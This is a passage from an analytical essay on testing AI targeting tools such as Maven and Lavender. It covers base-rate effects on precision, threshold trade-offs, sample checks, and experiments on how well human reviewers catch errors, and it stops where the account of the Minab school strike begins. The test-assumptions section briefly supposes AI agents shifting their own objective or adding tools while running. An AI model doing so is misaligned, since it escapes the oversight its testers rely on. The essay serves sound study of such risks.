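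Cases like the night shift, where only the use changes, are probably rare. When conditions in the world change at the same time, they can hide the change of use. If a drift monitor raises an alarm about snow and engineers retrain the model until its score recovers, everyone may think the problem is solved, even though the retraining has restored only the model's performance at detection.

### Eight assumptions behind military testing

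Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 distinct military testing practices. They examined what each practice assumes about the system being tested and identified eight assumptions in total. They argue that all eight hold less well for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions and tools.

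The paper excludes classical machine learning, which covers simple detectors like Maven's early ones, so any conclusion about detectors has to be inferred from the paper's definitions. Those definitions suggest that expanding a tool's role weakens most of the assumptions, even when the software is simple.

| What testers assume | A detector whose role grows | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Mostly holds, since it still only draws boxes | Weakens, since it devises new actions |
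| They can specify the inputs in advance | Holds if someone specifies the new ones | Weakens, since it picks its own sources |
| The connected systems stay fixed | Weakens as people connect more | Weakens further, since it may add tools while running |
| Repeated trials are draws from one stable process | Mostly holds | Weakens, since early differences build up |
| Evidence stays current until a declared change | Weakens, since a new use is not a declared change | Weakens further, since its memory alters its behaviour |
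| The objective stays fixed | Weakens, since people change it | Weakens further, since the agent may shift it too |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Weakens once other programs act on its labels | Weakens further, since agents exchange free text |
| A person can supervise and step in | Weakens as volume rises | Weakens further, since the system keeps changing |

The assumption about classes of behaviour is the clearest example of a problem specific to agents. Testers can't try everything, so they group similar cases and try one from each group. For a detector, "truck partly behind a wall" is a sensible group. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that moves units around a battlefield. It proposes sending a maintenance unit to another support area and, an hour before the main attack, reassigning the unit that screens it. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might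 put them in the same group and try only the harmless one.

A frozen detector will normally give the same answer in repeated trials on the same frame, but a language model's output can vary between runs, even at settings that users expect to be consistent. An agent adds to this variation because each step depends on the one before. Two staffs could give the same planning agent the same problem and receive different plans without either making a mistake.

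Memory creates a more awkward problem because it changes the system without a new version. Suppose an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. It may include its own guesses without distinguishing them from observations. After a month, it could be working from guesses that didn't exist when testers examined it. Testers could freeze the memory, but that would remove the continuity that makes it useful.

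The evidence is mostly reasoning, because Richard and colleagues inferred the effects of agents from published methods and did no experiments. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps. Their case is strong where it follows from how agents work, as it does with memory, but weaker on how large the problems are in practice.

### Why parts that pass can fail together

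Manson gave Hendrix an example from Afghanistan in 2001 that involved no AI. American forces were calling in a strike with a device that held the enemy's coordinates, and its battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had reset to its own position, and the strike hit the Americans. Starting up with its own position makes sense for a navigation device, and a weapon that goes to the coordinates it receives is working properly, but connecting the two caused the failure.

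Programs tested separately can fail in the same way when they are used together. Suppose the detector correctly reports where the truck was at six o'clock, and a second program correctly works out which aircraft can get there soonest. The aircraft arrives at 6.25, after the truck has moved. Both programs pass their own tests, but the bomb lands where the truck used to be because nobody specified how long a location stays valid.

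Small error rates also add up. Suppose one program detects the truck, another identifies its purpose, and a third tracks its location, and each is right nine times in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three are right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). If the same haze causes errors in all three, they will all be right more often than that, but they will also all be wrong at the same time more often, and their agreement can then look like confirmation.

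Errors can become more convincing as they pass from one tool to the next. For example, the detector labels an object "launcher" with a low score, and the map shows it as a plain icon. A language model then writes that there were four launchers in the area this week, and the officer reads this as a statement of fact, without the score. Richard and colleagues describe the same effect in chains of agents, where a mistake can seem more authoritative each time an agent relays it.

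People used to handle the steps between many of these parts. Drawing on her reporting in 2023 and 2024, Manson told Hendrix that the developers of Maven Smart System counted six points in the decision cycle that involved a human. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor. Tests of the separate parts would not have measured how many mistakes these people caught, so losing them would not change any part's score.

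The obvious remedy is to test the whole assembly, which should work reasonably well for a detector that feeds a map and a ranking program. It is harder with teams of agents. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A tester who ran such a system a few times couldn't tell whether the coordination had helped.

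### Does combat count as a test?

A commander might argue that Maven has already passed a harder test than any range could offer, because American forces have used it against thousands of real targets in Iran. This argument has some merit, since combat involves real weather, real fatigue and an enemy who is trying to win. DOT&E plans to use data from operational use of early software releases in its assessments. Combat can also reveal shortcomings. Manson said that the war in Ukraine tested Maven and that the system "still wasn't good enough", though the war also helped officials make the case that it was useful.

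Combat is good evidence about whether the software keeps running, whether soldiers choose to use it, and how fast they can work with it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the software picks the right targets, because checking that requires knowing what the targets really were. The organisers of an exercise know which vehicle is the launcher, but in a war often no one knows for certain, and there may be little left to examine after the strike.

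CSIS describes the video that Maven users watch after a strike. It can show that a truck is burning, but unless the cargo explodes, it may not show whether the truck carried rockets or bread. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes and destroys 95 trucks. If its records count every destroyed truck as a success, they will show a success rate of 95 per cent whether 5 of those trucks were civilian or 50.

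The record also leaves out everything the force didn't strike. Nobody inspects the trucks the software didn't flag, so a missed launcher is discovered only if it fires or someone finds it by other means. If developers later use the struck trucks as confirmed examples of launchers to train the next version, that version learns the old mistakes.

Some wrong strikes come to light, usually because survivors, journalists or investigators look into them. These cases are valuable, but they can't provide an error rate because they aren't a random sample. They are more likely to come from places that outsiders can reach and from strikes that killed many people.

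These problems can be avoided. Manson has heard the argument that systems like Maven could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data, which lets people trace it later. With such records, investigators could take a random sample of nominations, including ones that officers rejected, and find out from other sources what each object was. The Israeli army's check of several hundred people on Lavender's list was a rough version of this, done during a war. Such checks need people who have enough time and no stake in the result. DOT&E wants to learn more from operations, but Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, reports that Hegseth halved its staff.

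## What happens to an accuracy figure when the use changes?

A detector can work exactly as well in the field as it did in testing and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. This happens when military objects are much rarer in the field than they were in the test.

Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 per cent of the military objects it examines and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones. These figures are invented and don't describe Maven, Lavender or any other real system.

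### One detector, two precisions

Testers try the detector on 500 military and 500 civilian objects. It flags 450 of the military objects and 25 of the civilian ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 450 out of 475, or about 95 per cent.

An army then runs the detector over 100,000 objects in a war zone, with a base rate of 2 per cent military objects. The detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 military objects, the same share as in the test. It also flags 5 per cent of the 98,000 civilian objects, which is 4,900. Only 1,800 of its 6,700 flags are correct, so precision is about 27 per cent.

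The test had one civilian object for every military object, but in the field there are 49. If the tool mistakes civilian objects for military ones at the same rate, it will make 49 times as many of these mistakes for each military object.

The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-flag rate)]

The detector flags 0.90 of military objects (its detection rate) and 0.05 of civilian objects (its false-flag rate). In the field, correct flags make up 0.018 of everything examined and false flags 0.049, so the share of flags that are correct is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 0.27.

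| Base rate | Correct flags per 100,000 objects | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |

Testers have good reason to use a balanced test set, because a random 1,000 objects from the war zone would include only about 20 military ones, too few to measure the detection rate well. But it is a mistake to quote the precision from a balanced test as if it were a property of the detector alone. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose that evaluators of deepfake defences state the base rate behind any precision figure, which would be a sensible rule here too.

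Commanders can use other intelligence to decide where to point a detector, rather than pointing it at random objects. If this narrows the search to an area where 10 per cent of objects are military, precision rises to 67 per cent, but the commander needs some evidence for the 10 per cent.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the same effect in financial data. Their detector flagged sharp price moves in share-index futures as signs of an official economic announcement, and they could check every flag against the official dates. On two calendars where most or all of the candidate days were real announcement days, precision averaged 95.5 per cent. On a third, where about one candidate day in ten was real, precision was 18.3 per cent, close to the 17.7 per cent the formula had predicted.

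Huang and colleagues' detector also had a programming error that made it flag about a third of ordinary days. The error hardly showed on the first two calendars, which contained few ordinary days or none. They conclude that a test with a high base rate provides almost no evidence about how a detector will behave at a low one. That conclusion is a little too strong for the balanced test in the example, which includes 500 civilian objects.

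Even so, a test on 500 civilian objects leaves the false-flag rate uncertain. Twenty-five false flags are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3.4 to 7.3 per cent, so precision in the field could be between 35 and 20 per cent. For 95 per cent precision at this base rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than one civilian object in 1,000. Even a perfect score on the test could not establish that, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of civilian objects has about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 500 of them, and its precision in the field would be about 75 per cent.

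### Which "accuracy"?

Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that the detector classifies correctly, rises in the example from 92.5 per cent in the test to 94.9 per cent in the field. Civilian objects make up 98 per cent of those in the field, and the detector correctly ignores most of them. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore score 98 per cent there.

People easily confuse these measures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of cancers and clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. Yet when physicians are asked how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer, they often give the detection rate.

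"False-positive rate" can also mislead, because the term is used for two different quantities. Wolf argues that establishing this rate is the first precaution an army can take with such a system, and defines it as the rate at which the system classifies non-targets as targets. But in one of Wolf's examples, a rate of 1 in 100 means that one flagged person in 100 is not a target. In the detector example, the first quantity is 5 per cent and the second is 73 per cent. A military lawyer who hears "5 per cent false positives" needs to ask whether that means 5 per cent of non-targets or 5 per cent of everything flagged.

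A very small error rate can also mislead when the population is large. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) describes leaked slides about a US National Security Agency program that searched the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan. Some tests had an error rate of 0.18 per cent, which could mean about 99,000 people wrongly labelled. The lowest rate on the slides, 0.008 per cent, would still mean 4,400. These figures don't show that anyone attacked those people. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* cautioned that outsiders did not know what the agency did with the results.

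### Why 27 per cent can be good enough for an analyst

The detector is excellent for an analyst who has to search 100,000 objects. Examining them all at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours. Examining only the 6,700 flagged objects would take about 1,117 hours and find 1,800 of the 2,000 military ones. If she picked 6,700 objects at random, she would expect to find 134 military ones.

She can also use the flags to estimate a total. The raw count of 6,700 is more than three times too high, but if she knows the detector's error rates, she can correct it without finding out which flags are false. If every object were civilian, there would be 5,000 flags, and each military object adds 0.85 of a flag on average (0.90 − 0.05). The extra 1,700 flags imply 1,700 ÷ 0.85, or 2,000 military objects. The estimate is sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. Using a false-flag rate of 6 per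 cent instead of 5 would give her about 830.

An officer nominating targets can't correct his list this way. If he nominates all 6,700 flagged objects, he puts forward 4,900 civilian objects for attack, roughly three in four of the total.

### What moving the threshold does

Detectors of this kind usually give each object a score and flag those above a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose the officer lowers the threshold, and the detector then finds 97 per cent of military objects but wrongly flags 10 per cent of civilian ones. It now makes 1,940 correct flags and 9,800 false ones, and precision falls to about 17 per cent.

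The flags added by lowering the threshold are much less accurate than that average. They cover 140 more military objects and 4,900 more civilian ones, so fewer than 3 per cent are correct, which is barely better than choosing objects at random. For the same reason, the names added when officers lowered Lavender's threshold were probably less reliable than those already on the list, though nobody has published figures showing by how much.

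Raising the threshold creates the opposite problem, because the system then misses more targets. Wolf imagines a system in which 99 per cent of people who match every feature of a profile are targets, but only half of all targets match every feature. An army that required a full match would be wrong about only 1 per cent of the people it identified, but it would miss half of all targets.

Choosing between these errors is a judgement about harm, although it can look like a technical setting. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) notes that vendors or agencies often set the thresholds of police systems quietly, while in medicine the harm of each kind of error is weighed openly. A threshold chosen in testing can also be wrong for use in the field. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) studied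 30 medical image tasks and found that thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over when the base rate changed.

Engineers can recalibrate the scores by rescaling them so that a score of 0.27 means a 27 per cent chance. Godau and colleagues did this using an estimate of the new base rate, and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25 per cent. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, an analysis of tools that predict violent crime, Pollanen (2026) proves that such rescaling can't improve a tool's ability to separate true cases from false ones. Recalibrated scores help people choose a better threshold, but the trade-off between missed objects and false flags stays the same.

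Pollanen measures this ability as the detection rate divided by the false-flag rate. The detector in the example has a ratio of 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05). At a base rate of 2 per cent, a tool needs a ratio of 49 for half its flags to be correct, and 441 for 90 per cent to be correct. Lowering the threshold cuts the detector's ratio to 9.7.

### What this leaves for reviewers

Suppose the commander wants a final list that is 95 per cent correct, matching the test result. If the reviewers keep all 1,800 military objects, the list can include only about 95 civilian ones, so they have to reject about 4,805 of the 4,900 false flags, or 98 per cent.

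In Pollanen's terms, the reviewers need a ratio of about 52, nearly three times the detector's. The detector has already screened out the civilian objects that are easier to identify, so the ones that reach the reviewers are those that look most military.

Less demanding review produces a much worse list. If reviewers keep every real target but catch only half of the false flags, the list is 42 per cent correct. If they catch 90 per cent, it is 79 per cent correct. Wolf adds that reviewers reject some real targets by mistake, so stricter review also has a military drawback.

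At ten minutes each, reviewing 6,700 flags takes about 1,117 hours, or 140 eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, it takes about 37 hours, less than five shifts. Lowering the threshold increases these totals to about 1,957 and 65 hours. A busy headquarters would be tempted to use the shorter review to save time, but these figures don't measure how many mistakes a person can catch in 20 seconds.

Elliott, writing for Opinio Juris, made a similar estimate for the first days of the Gaza war. Israel's public figures worked out to about 36 targets an hour, and he guessed that perhaps ten military lawyers were available at any time to review them. That allows nearly 17 minutes of one lawyer's time per target, with no breaks or other duties. Elliott thought diligent review at that pace implausible. A former military lawyer reasonably objected in the comments that not every target file needs a lawyer.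 The number of lawyers is also a guess, but anyone can repeat the calculation for a headquarters that publishes its staffing.

### What a sample check can establish

An army can avoid relying on a misleading test set by checking a random sample of the flags a tool produces in the field. The reported check of Lavender, which gave a figure of 90 per cent, did this. It was better evidence than a balanced laboratory test would have been, because a sample of actual flags reflects how rare militants are in the population.

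The exact sample size is not public, but suppose it was 300 people, with 30 errors. Another random 300 from the same list might have contained 24 errors or 37, so the error rate for the whole list is uncertain. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either side of the sample's 10 per cent error rate gives an approximate 95 per cent interval of 6.6 to 13.4 per cent. The Wilson method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes as more reliable for small samples, gives 7.1 to 13.9 per cent.

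On a list of 37,000 people, that is about 2,600 to 5,100 wrongly marked. A sample of 900 with the same share of errors would narrow the interval to roughly 8 to 12 per cent.

The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of software that classifies brain scans, notes that its Wilson interval leaves out problems such as effects shared by all the scans from one site. Lavender's check could have had several problems that a larger sample would not fix.

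The checkers' own labels may have been wrong. If 27 of the 270 people they counted as correct were police officers, the sample contained 57 errors, or 19 per cent. That would be about 7,000 people on the full list. Huang and colleagues point out that false positives are hard to identify from a detector's list alone, and that they could do so only because they had independent official records. Checkers who relied on the same surveillance data as the software could easily have repeated its mistakes.

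The threshold also changed. Suppose the checkers sampled a list of 20,000 names, of which 10 per cent were wrong, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names, of which 40 per cent were wrong. The combined list would have 8,800 errors, or 24 per cent, while officers continued to quote the original 10 per cent.

The interval also doesn't apply to a different population. NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. A random sample supports a claim about the list it came from, as that list stood when the checkers drew the sample. It can't reflect later changes, such as people fleeing their homes or passing on their phones.

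A rough comparison suggests that something like this happened. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people listed were militants, the list contained 33,300 militants, more than the pre-war estimates for Hamas's military wing. Islamic Jihad members or low estimates may explain some of the gap, but Lavender's list would also have had to include nearly every militant in Gaza. More likely, the 90 per cent figure didn't hold for the longest list, or "affiliation" included people who were not fighters.

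One officer told +972 Magazine that "mistakes were treated statistically". Statistics are a sound way to estimate how many people are on a list by mistake, but they can't show which people those are.

### Comparing the harm in the two roles

Godau and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by its expected cost, which weights each kind of error by how often it happens and how much harm it does. For the detector, a simple version is:

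expected harm = (missed objects × harm of each miss) + (false flags acted on × harm of each)

In this example, a false flag wastes ten minutes of an analyst's time, which counts as one unit of harm. A missed military object counts as 50 units in either role. For nominations, the example assumes that a strike follows every flag that passes review, and a strike on a civilian object counts as 1,000 units. These weights are invented, and 1,000 is surely too low if people die. The table leaves out the reviewers' time.

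| Role | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 14,900 | 12,800 |
| Nomination, reviewers reject 98% of false flags | 108,000 | 199,000 |
| Nomination, reviewers reject half | 2,460,000 | 4,903,000 |

Lowering the threshold helps the analyst but gives worse results in both versions of nomination, so an engineer who chose the best setting for analysis would have chosen the worse one for nomination.

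This result doesn't depend much on the exact weights. The lower threshold adds 35 false flags for every extra military object it finds. When the tool is used for analysis, checking those flags wastes about six hours per extra object, which may well be worth it to find a hidden launcher. If the tool nominates targets without review, the lower threshold would make sense only if missing one military object were at least 35 times as bad as striking a civilian one.

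The effect of lowering the threshold depends heavily on how many false flags reviewers reject. If they reject 98 per cent, the lower threshold leads to 140 more strikes on military objects and 98 more on civilian objects. Some commanders might defend that result when the military objects are missile launchers. If reviewers reject only half, the lower threshold leads to the same 140 additional strikes on military objects but 2,450 more on civilian objects.

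## Can human review make up for the missing tests?

The main defence of scope growth is that a person still decides. If an officer examines every target the tool nominates before anyone fires, it may not matter much that nobody tested the tool for that task, because the officer will reject its mistakes. The Pentagon relies on a version of this argument when it promises that Agent Network will not select targets autonomously.

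Human review can make up for missing tests, but it makes the reviewing officer part of the safety system, so someone has to measure how many mistakes the officer catches. Experiments have found that military personnel don't simply obey AI advice, contrary to what many critics assumed. But no public study has measured how many of a real tool's errors reviewers catch at wartime pace.

### What a reviewer needs

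Suppose the truck software nominates a flatbed as a rocket launcher. To catch a mistake, the officer reviewing the nomination needs information the software didn't use, such as a report from someone who saw the truck being unloaded. If all she has is the same video frame with a yellow box on it, she can only judge whether "launcher" is a reasonable reading of the picture.

When reports don't separate the software's findings from those of analysts, as happened in Israel, it is hard to tell which information is independent. A commander with two matching reports couldn't tell whether both relied on the same evidence.

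Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bill in the US Congress would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years. That is a good start, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent of the data the AI used. If the software relied on an old database entry that a person wrote, a commander could check the target against the same entry, satisfy the rule and repeat the error.

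The officer also needs enough time to use what she has. The advocacy group ARI has asked Congress to require that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The aim is right, but the requirement would be hard to enforce without some way of measuring judgement. One Israeli officer described 20-second reviews, which would rarely leave time to open a second source.

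She needs the skill to recognise the software's particular mistakes, such as those involving tarpaulins, and real authority to refuse. If her commander is short of targets and asks her to explain every rejection but no approvals, she will probably approve more than she should.

Finally, she needs to learn which of her past decisions were wrong. If an officer has approved 500 trucks but never heard what was in them, there is no reason to think the practice has improved her judgment.

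### What the experiments found

Reviewers can trust a tool too much, accepting its output without enough checking (automation bias), or too little, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it (algorithm aversion). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which a Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft and three people died, partly because its operators' practice was to default to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

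Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

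Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more likely to defer to it, which is a concern for a platform like Maven that gains tens of thousands of users in a year.

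However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Among those with weak practice scores, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

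In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier trials, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the survey group. But these rates include trials in which the AI was right, about half of the total, where this mistake was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' model estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group. The model adjusted for practice scores, which were much higher among the cadets.

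Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, and conclude that under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. This figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. The analysis has almost the same number, 516. The paper describes selecting only trials in which the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer, but judging by the count, Kahn and colleagues seem to have included every easier round with AI advice. If so, many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had already answered correctly.

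The most important result for scope growth is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", but in only 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

Kahn and colleagues see this as a healthy sign, since the cadets' trust followed the evidence. That was true in the experiment, where the testing was described as covering the same task under the same conditions. But an officer at a headquarters may hear only that a tool is "tested", when the tests covered labelling video. If he reacts as the cadets did, he will check the tool's nominations less carefully because of tests that provide little evidence about them.

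The task also differed from targeting, since identifying an aircraft is closer to labelling than to approving a strike. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The design couldn't detect errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the software didn't flag it.

An Australian experiment tested a task closer to a decision to fire. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and had to click a mouse to shoot if someone showed hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often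 the trainees chose correctly.

That is encouraging, but the trainees could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera, and they knew in advance that the labels might be wrong. An officer looking at an icon on a map can't check it that way. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

The study closest to real target approval is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Its abstract, reproduced by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system and two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The difference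 was greatest when they expected heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when they received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that they review targets well, because a reviewer can approve fewer strikes without being any better at spotting wrong targets. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and a distrustful reviewer rejects 30 per cent of all nominations at random. That leaves 700 nominations, 70 of them wrong, so the error rate is still 10 per cent. Similarly, more detailed information improves review only if the additional approvals go to correct targets.

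The Israeli officers who described using Lavender may have shown less of this caution because, by their own account, they were following a policy of treating its output more or less as an order. A reader of Schneier's blog raised another possibility, that people behave differently when researchers are watching, but the policy is a better explanation. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that if an organisation instructs personnel, through its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the individual's psychology. Training people to resist automation bias wouldn't fix such a policy.

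Officers of higher rank have been surveyed, but have not taken part in comparable tests of performance. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in AI across nine descriptions of a large war (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The descriptions differed in features such as the AI's purpose, its precision and the number of civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was about 0.07 higher when the AI collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and 0.11 higher at the greatest precision than at a moderate level. Lushenko's earlier summary, *Trust but verify* (2024), describes service members as generally sceptical about teaming up with machines.

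These officers clearly distinguish between analysis and attack. That is reassuring if a tool's role changes openly, but less so if the same map and yellow boxes stay on the screen and nobody says their purpose has changed. The survey also measured what officers said about trust, not whether they could spot a bad target.

### Why the person and the tool need a joint test

Testers might examine the software and the reviewer separately and multiply the results. This works only if their mistakes are unrelated.

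Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations and 100 are wrong. In a separate test, a human reviewer caught 90 per cent of mistakes. If the kinds of mistakes the reviewer tends to miss are unrelated to the kinds the software tends to make, 10 wrong nominations get through.

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 mistakes come from out-of-date database entries, such as warehouses the enemy left last year, and that the reviewer checks nominations against the same database. The entries match the nominations, so he catches none of those 60. He catches 36 of the other 40, and 64 wrong nominations get through. The separate test scores haven't changed, but more than six times as many errors reach the commander.

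| | Wrong nominations approved after one reviewer | After two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 10 | 1 |
| 60 mistakes from a shared database | 64 | about 60 |

Adding a second reviewer barely helps if both reviewers use the shared database. A different source would help much more, even if only one person had time to check it.

Reviewers can also adopt the software's errors if they see its answer first. An officer who marks a blurred truck "unclear" before seeing the software's label, "launcher", has given a second opinion. If she sees the label first, she may only consider whether it is plausible. The West Point experiment avoided this problem by making cadets answer before they received any advice, but in demonstrations of Maven Smart System the yellow box is already on the screen. The Australian trainees saw the labels from the start and weren't noticeably swayed, so the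 effect isn't inevitable, but they were working from a clear picture.

Adding a person doesn't always improve the result. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the more capable of the two alone. The result can also depend on the person. According to a reader of the tables in *Black Box Warfare*, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Tests of the software alone would not reveal this.

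Richard and colleagues describe supervision as a property of the operator and the system together, and warn that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee it. Their review doesn't fully assess supervision, partly because that requires experiments with human subjects, which their collection of testing practices did not cover. They also point out that people can judge how much to rely on a system only if they know how well it performs.

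Review can't easily replace testing, because an officer who doesn't know whether one nomination in 100 is wrong or one in three can't know how carefully to check each one. She could investigate every object as if the software had never flagged it. That would make up for the missing tests, but it would give up much of the speed that the force bought the software for.

### Does the time saved go to judgement?

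Supporters argue that these tools give people more time to think. CSIS claims that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement because people still validate the AI's labels through its interface. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that good data and clear human judgement become more valuable as machines make prediction easier. Military users also value the tools. Lushenko told Small Wars Journal (2026) that systems like Maven have been strong assets, though he wants guidelines on their use and on who is accountable for misuse.

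Cukor's recollection that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data gives the argument some support. At that rate, an analyst who spent an hour on a case had less than two minutes to analyse it. If software took over all of the collecting, the same staff could handle ten times as many cases and still have six minutes to analyse each one, more than three times as long as before. Critics of fast review tend to overlook how little time analysts may have had for judgement under the old system.

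But the other well-known claim for Maven, that about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000, suggests that staff had less time for judgement. If the two cells handled equal numbers of targets, each hour of staff time per target fell to 36 seconds. Under Cukor's 3 per cent, analysis alone would have taken 108 seconds of that hour. Cukor was speaking roughly about intelligence work in general, not measuring the Iraq cell, so this doesn't prove that thinking time fell. It does show that if a force uses the time saved to cut staff or strike more targets, it can't also use that time for judgement.

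Supporting the claim about judgement would require comparing how many wrong targets a staff approves with and without the software, at the staff's real working pace. No such comparison is public for Maven.

Finding targets faster can also increase destruction, even when every review is sound. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war permit armies to strike lawful targets but don't require it. They add that armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or attack everything. In a hypothetical example, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A reviewer who checks only whether each target is lawful could approve them all. One remedy he discusses is to presume that AI-assisted strikes are illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds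 a fixed threshold. He presents the argument as theoretical and says it is still unclear whether armies without such tools would destroy much less.

At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses worried about the pace of AI-enabled decisions said that human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over them, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their distinction between approving a target and authenticating it is useful, because an officer can approve hundreds of nominations in a day without confirming that the software has identified any of them correctly. The witnesses warned of this risk but did not measure how often it happens.

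Congress may not be in a good position to find out whether a person is always involved in approving strikes. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that his committee didn't have a detailed enough view to know (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said, adding that he wasn't looking for that level of detail.

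## Did reliance on Maven contribute to the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. There is strong evidence that American forces carried it out, although the Pentagon has never formally said so. According to nearly every account, US military records still listed the site as part of a neighbouring base. The accounts differ on why nobody noticed the error, and people involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry have said that some staff trusted Maven too much. Reliance on Maven probably did contribute, but there is too little public evidence to determine how much.

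### The morning of the strike

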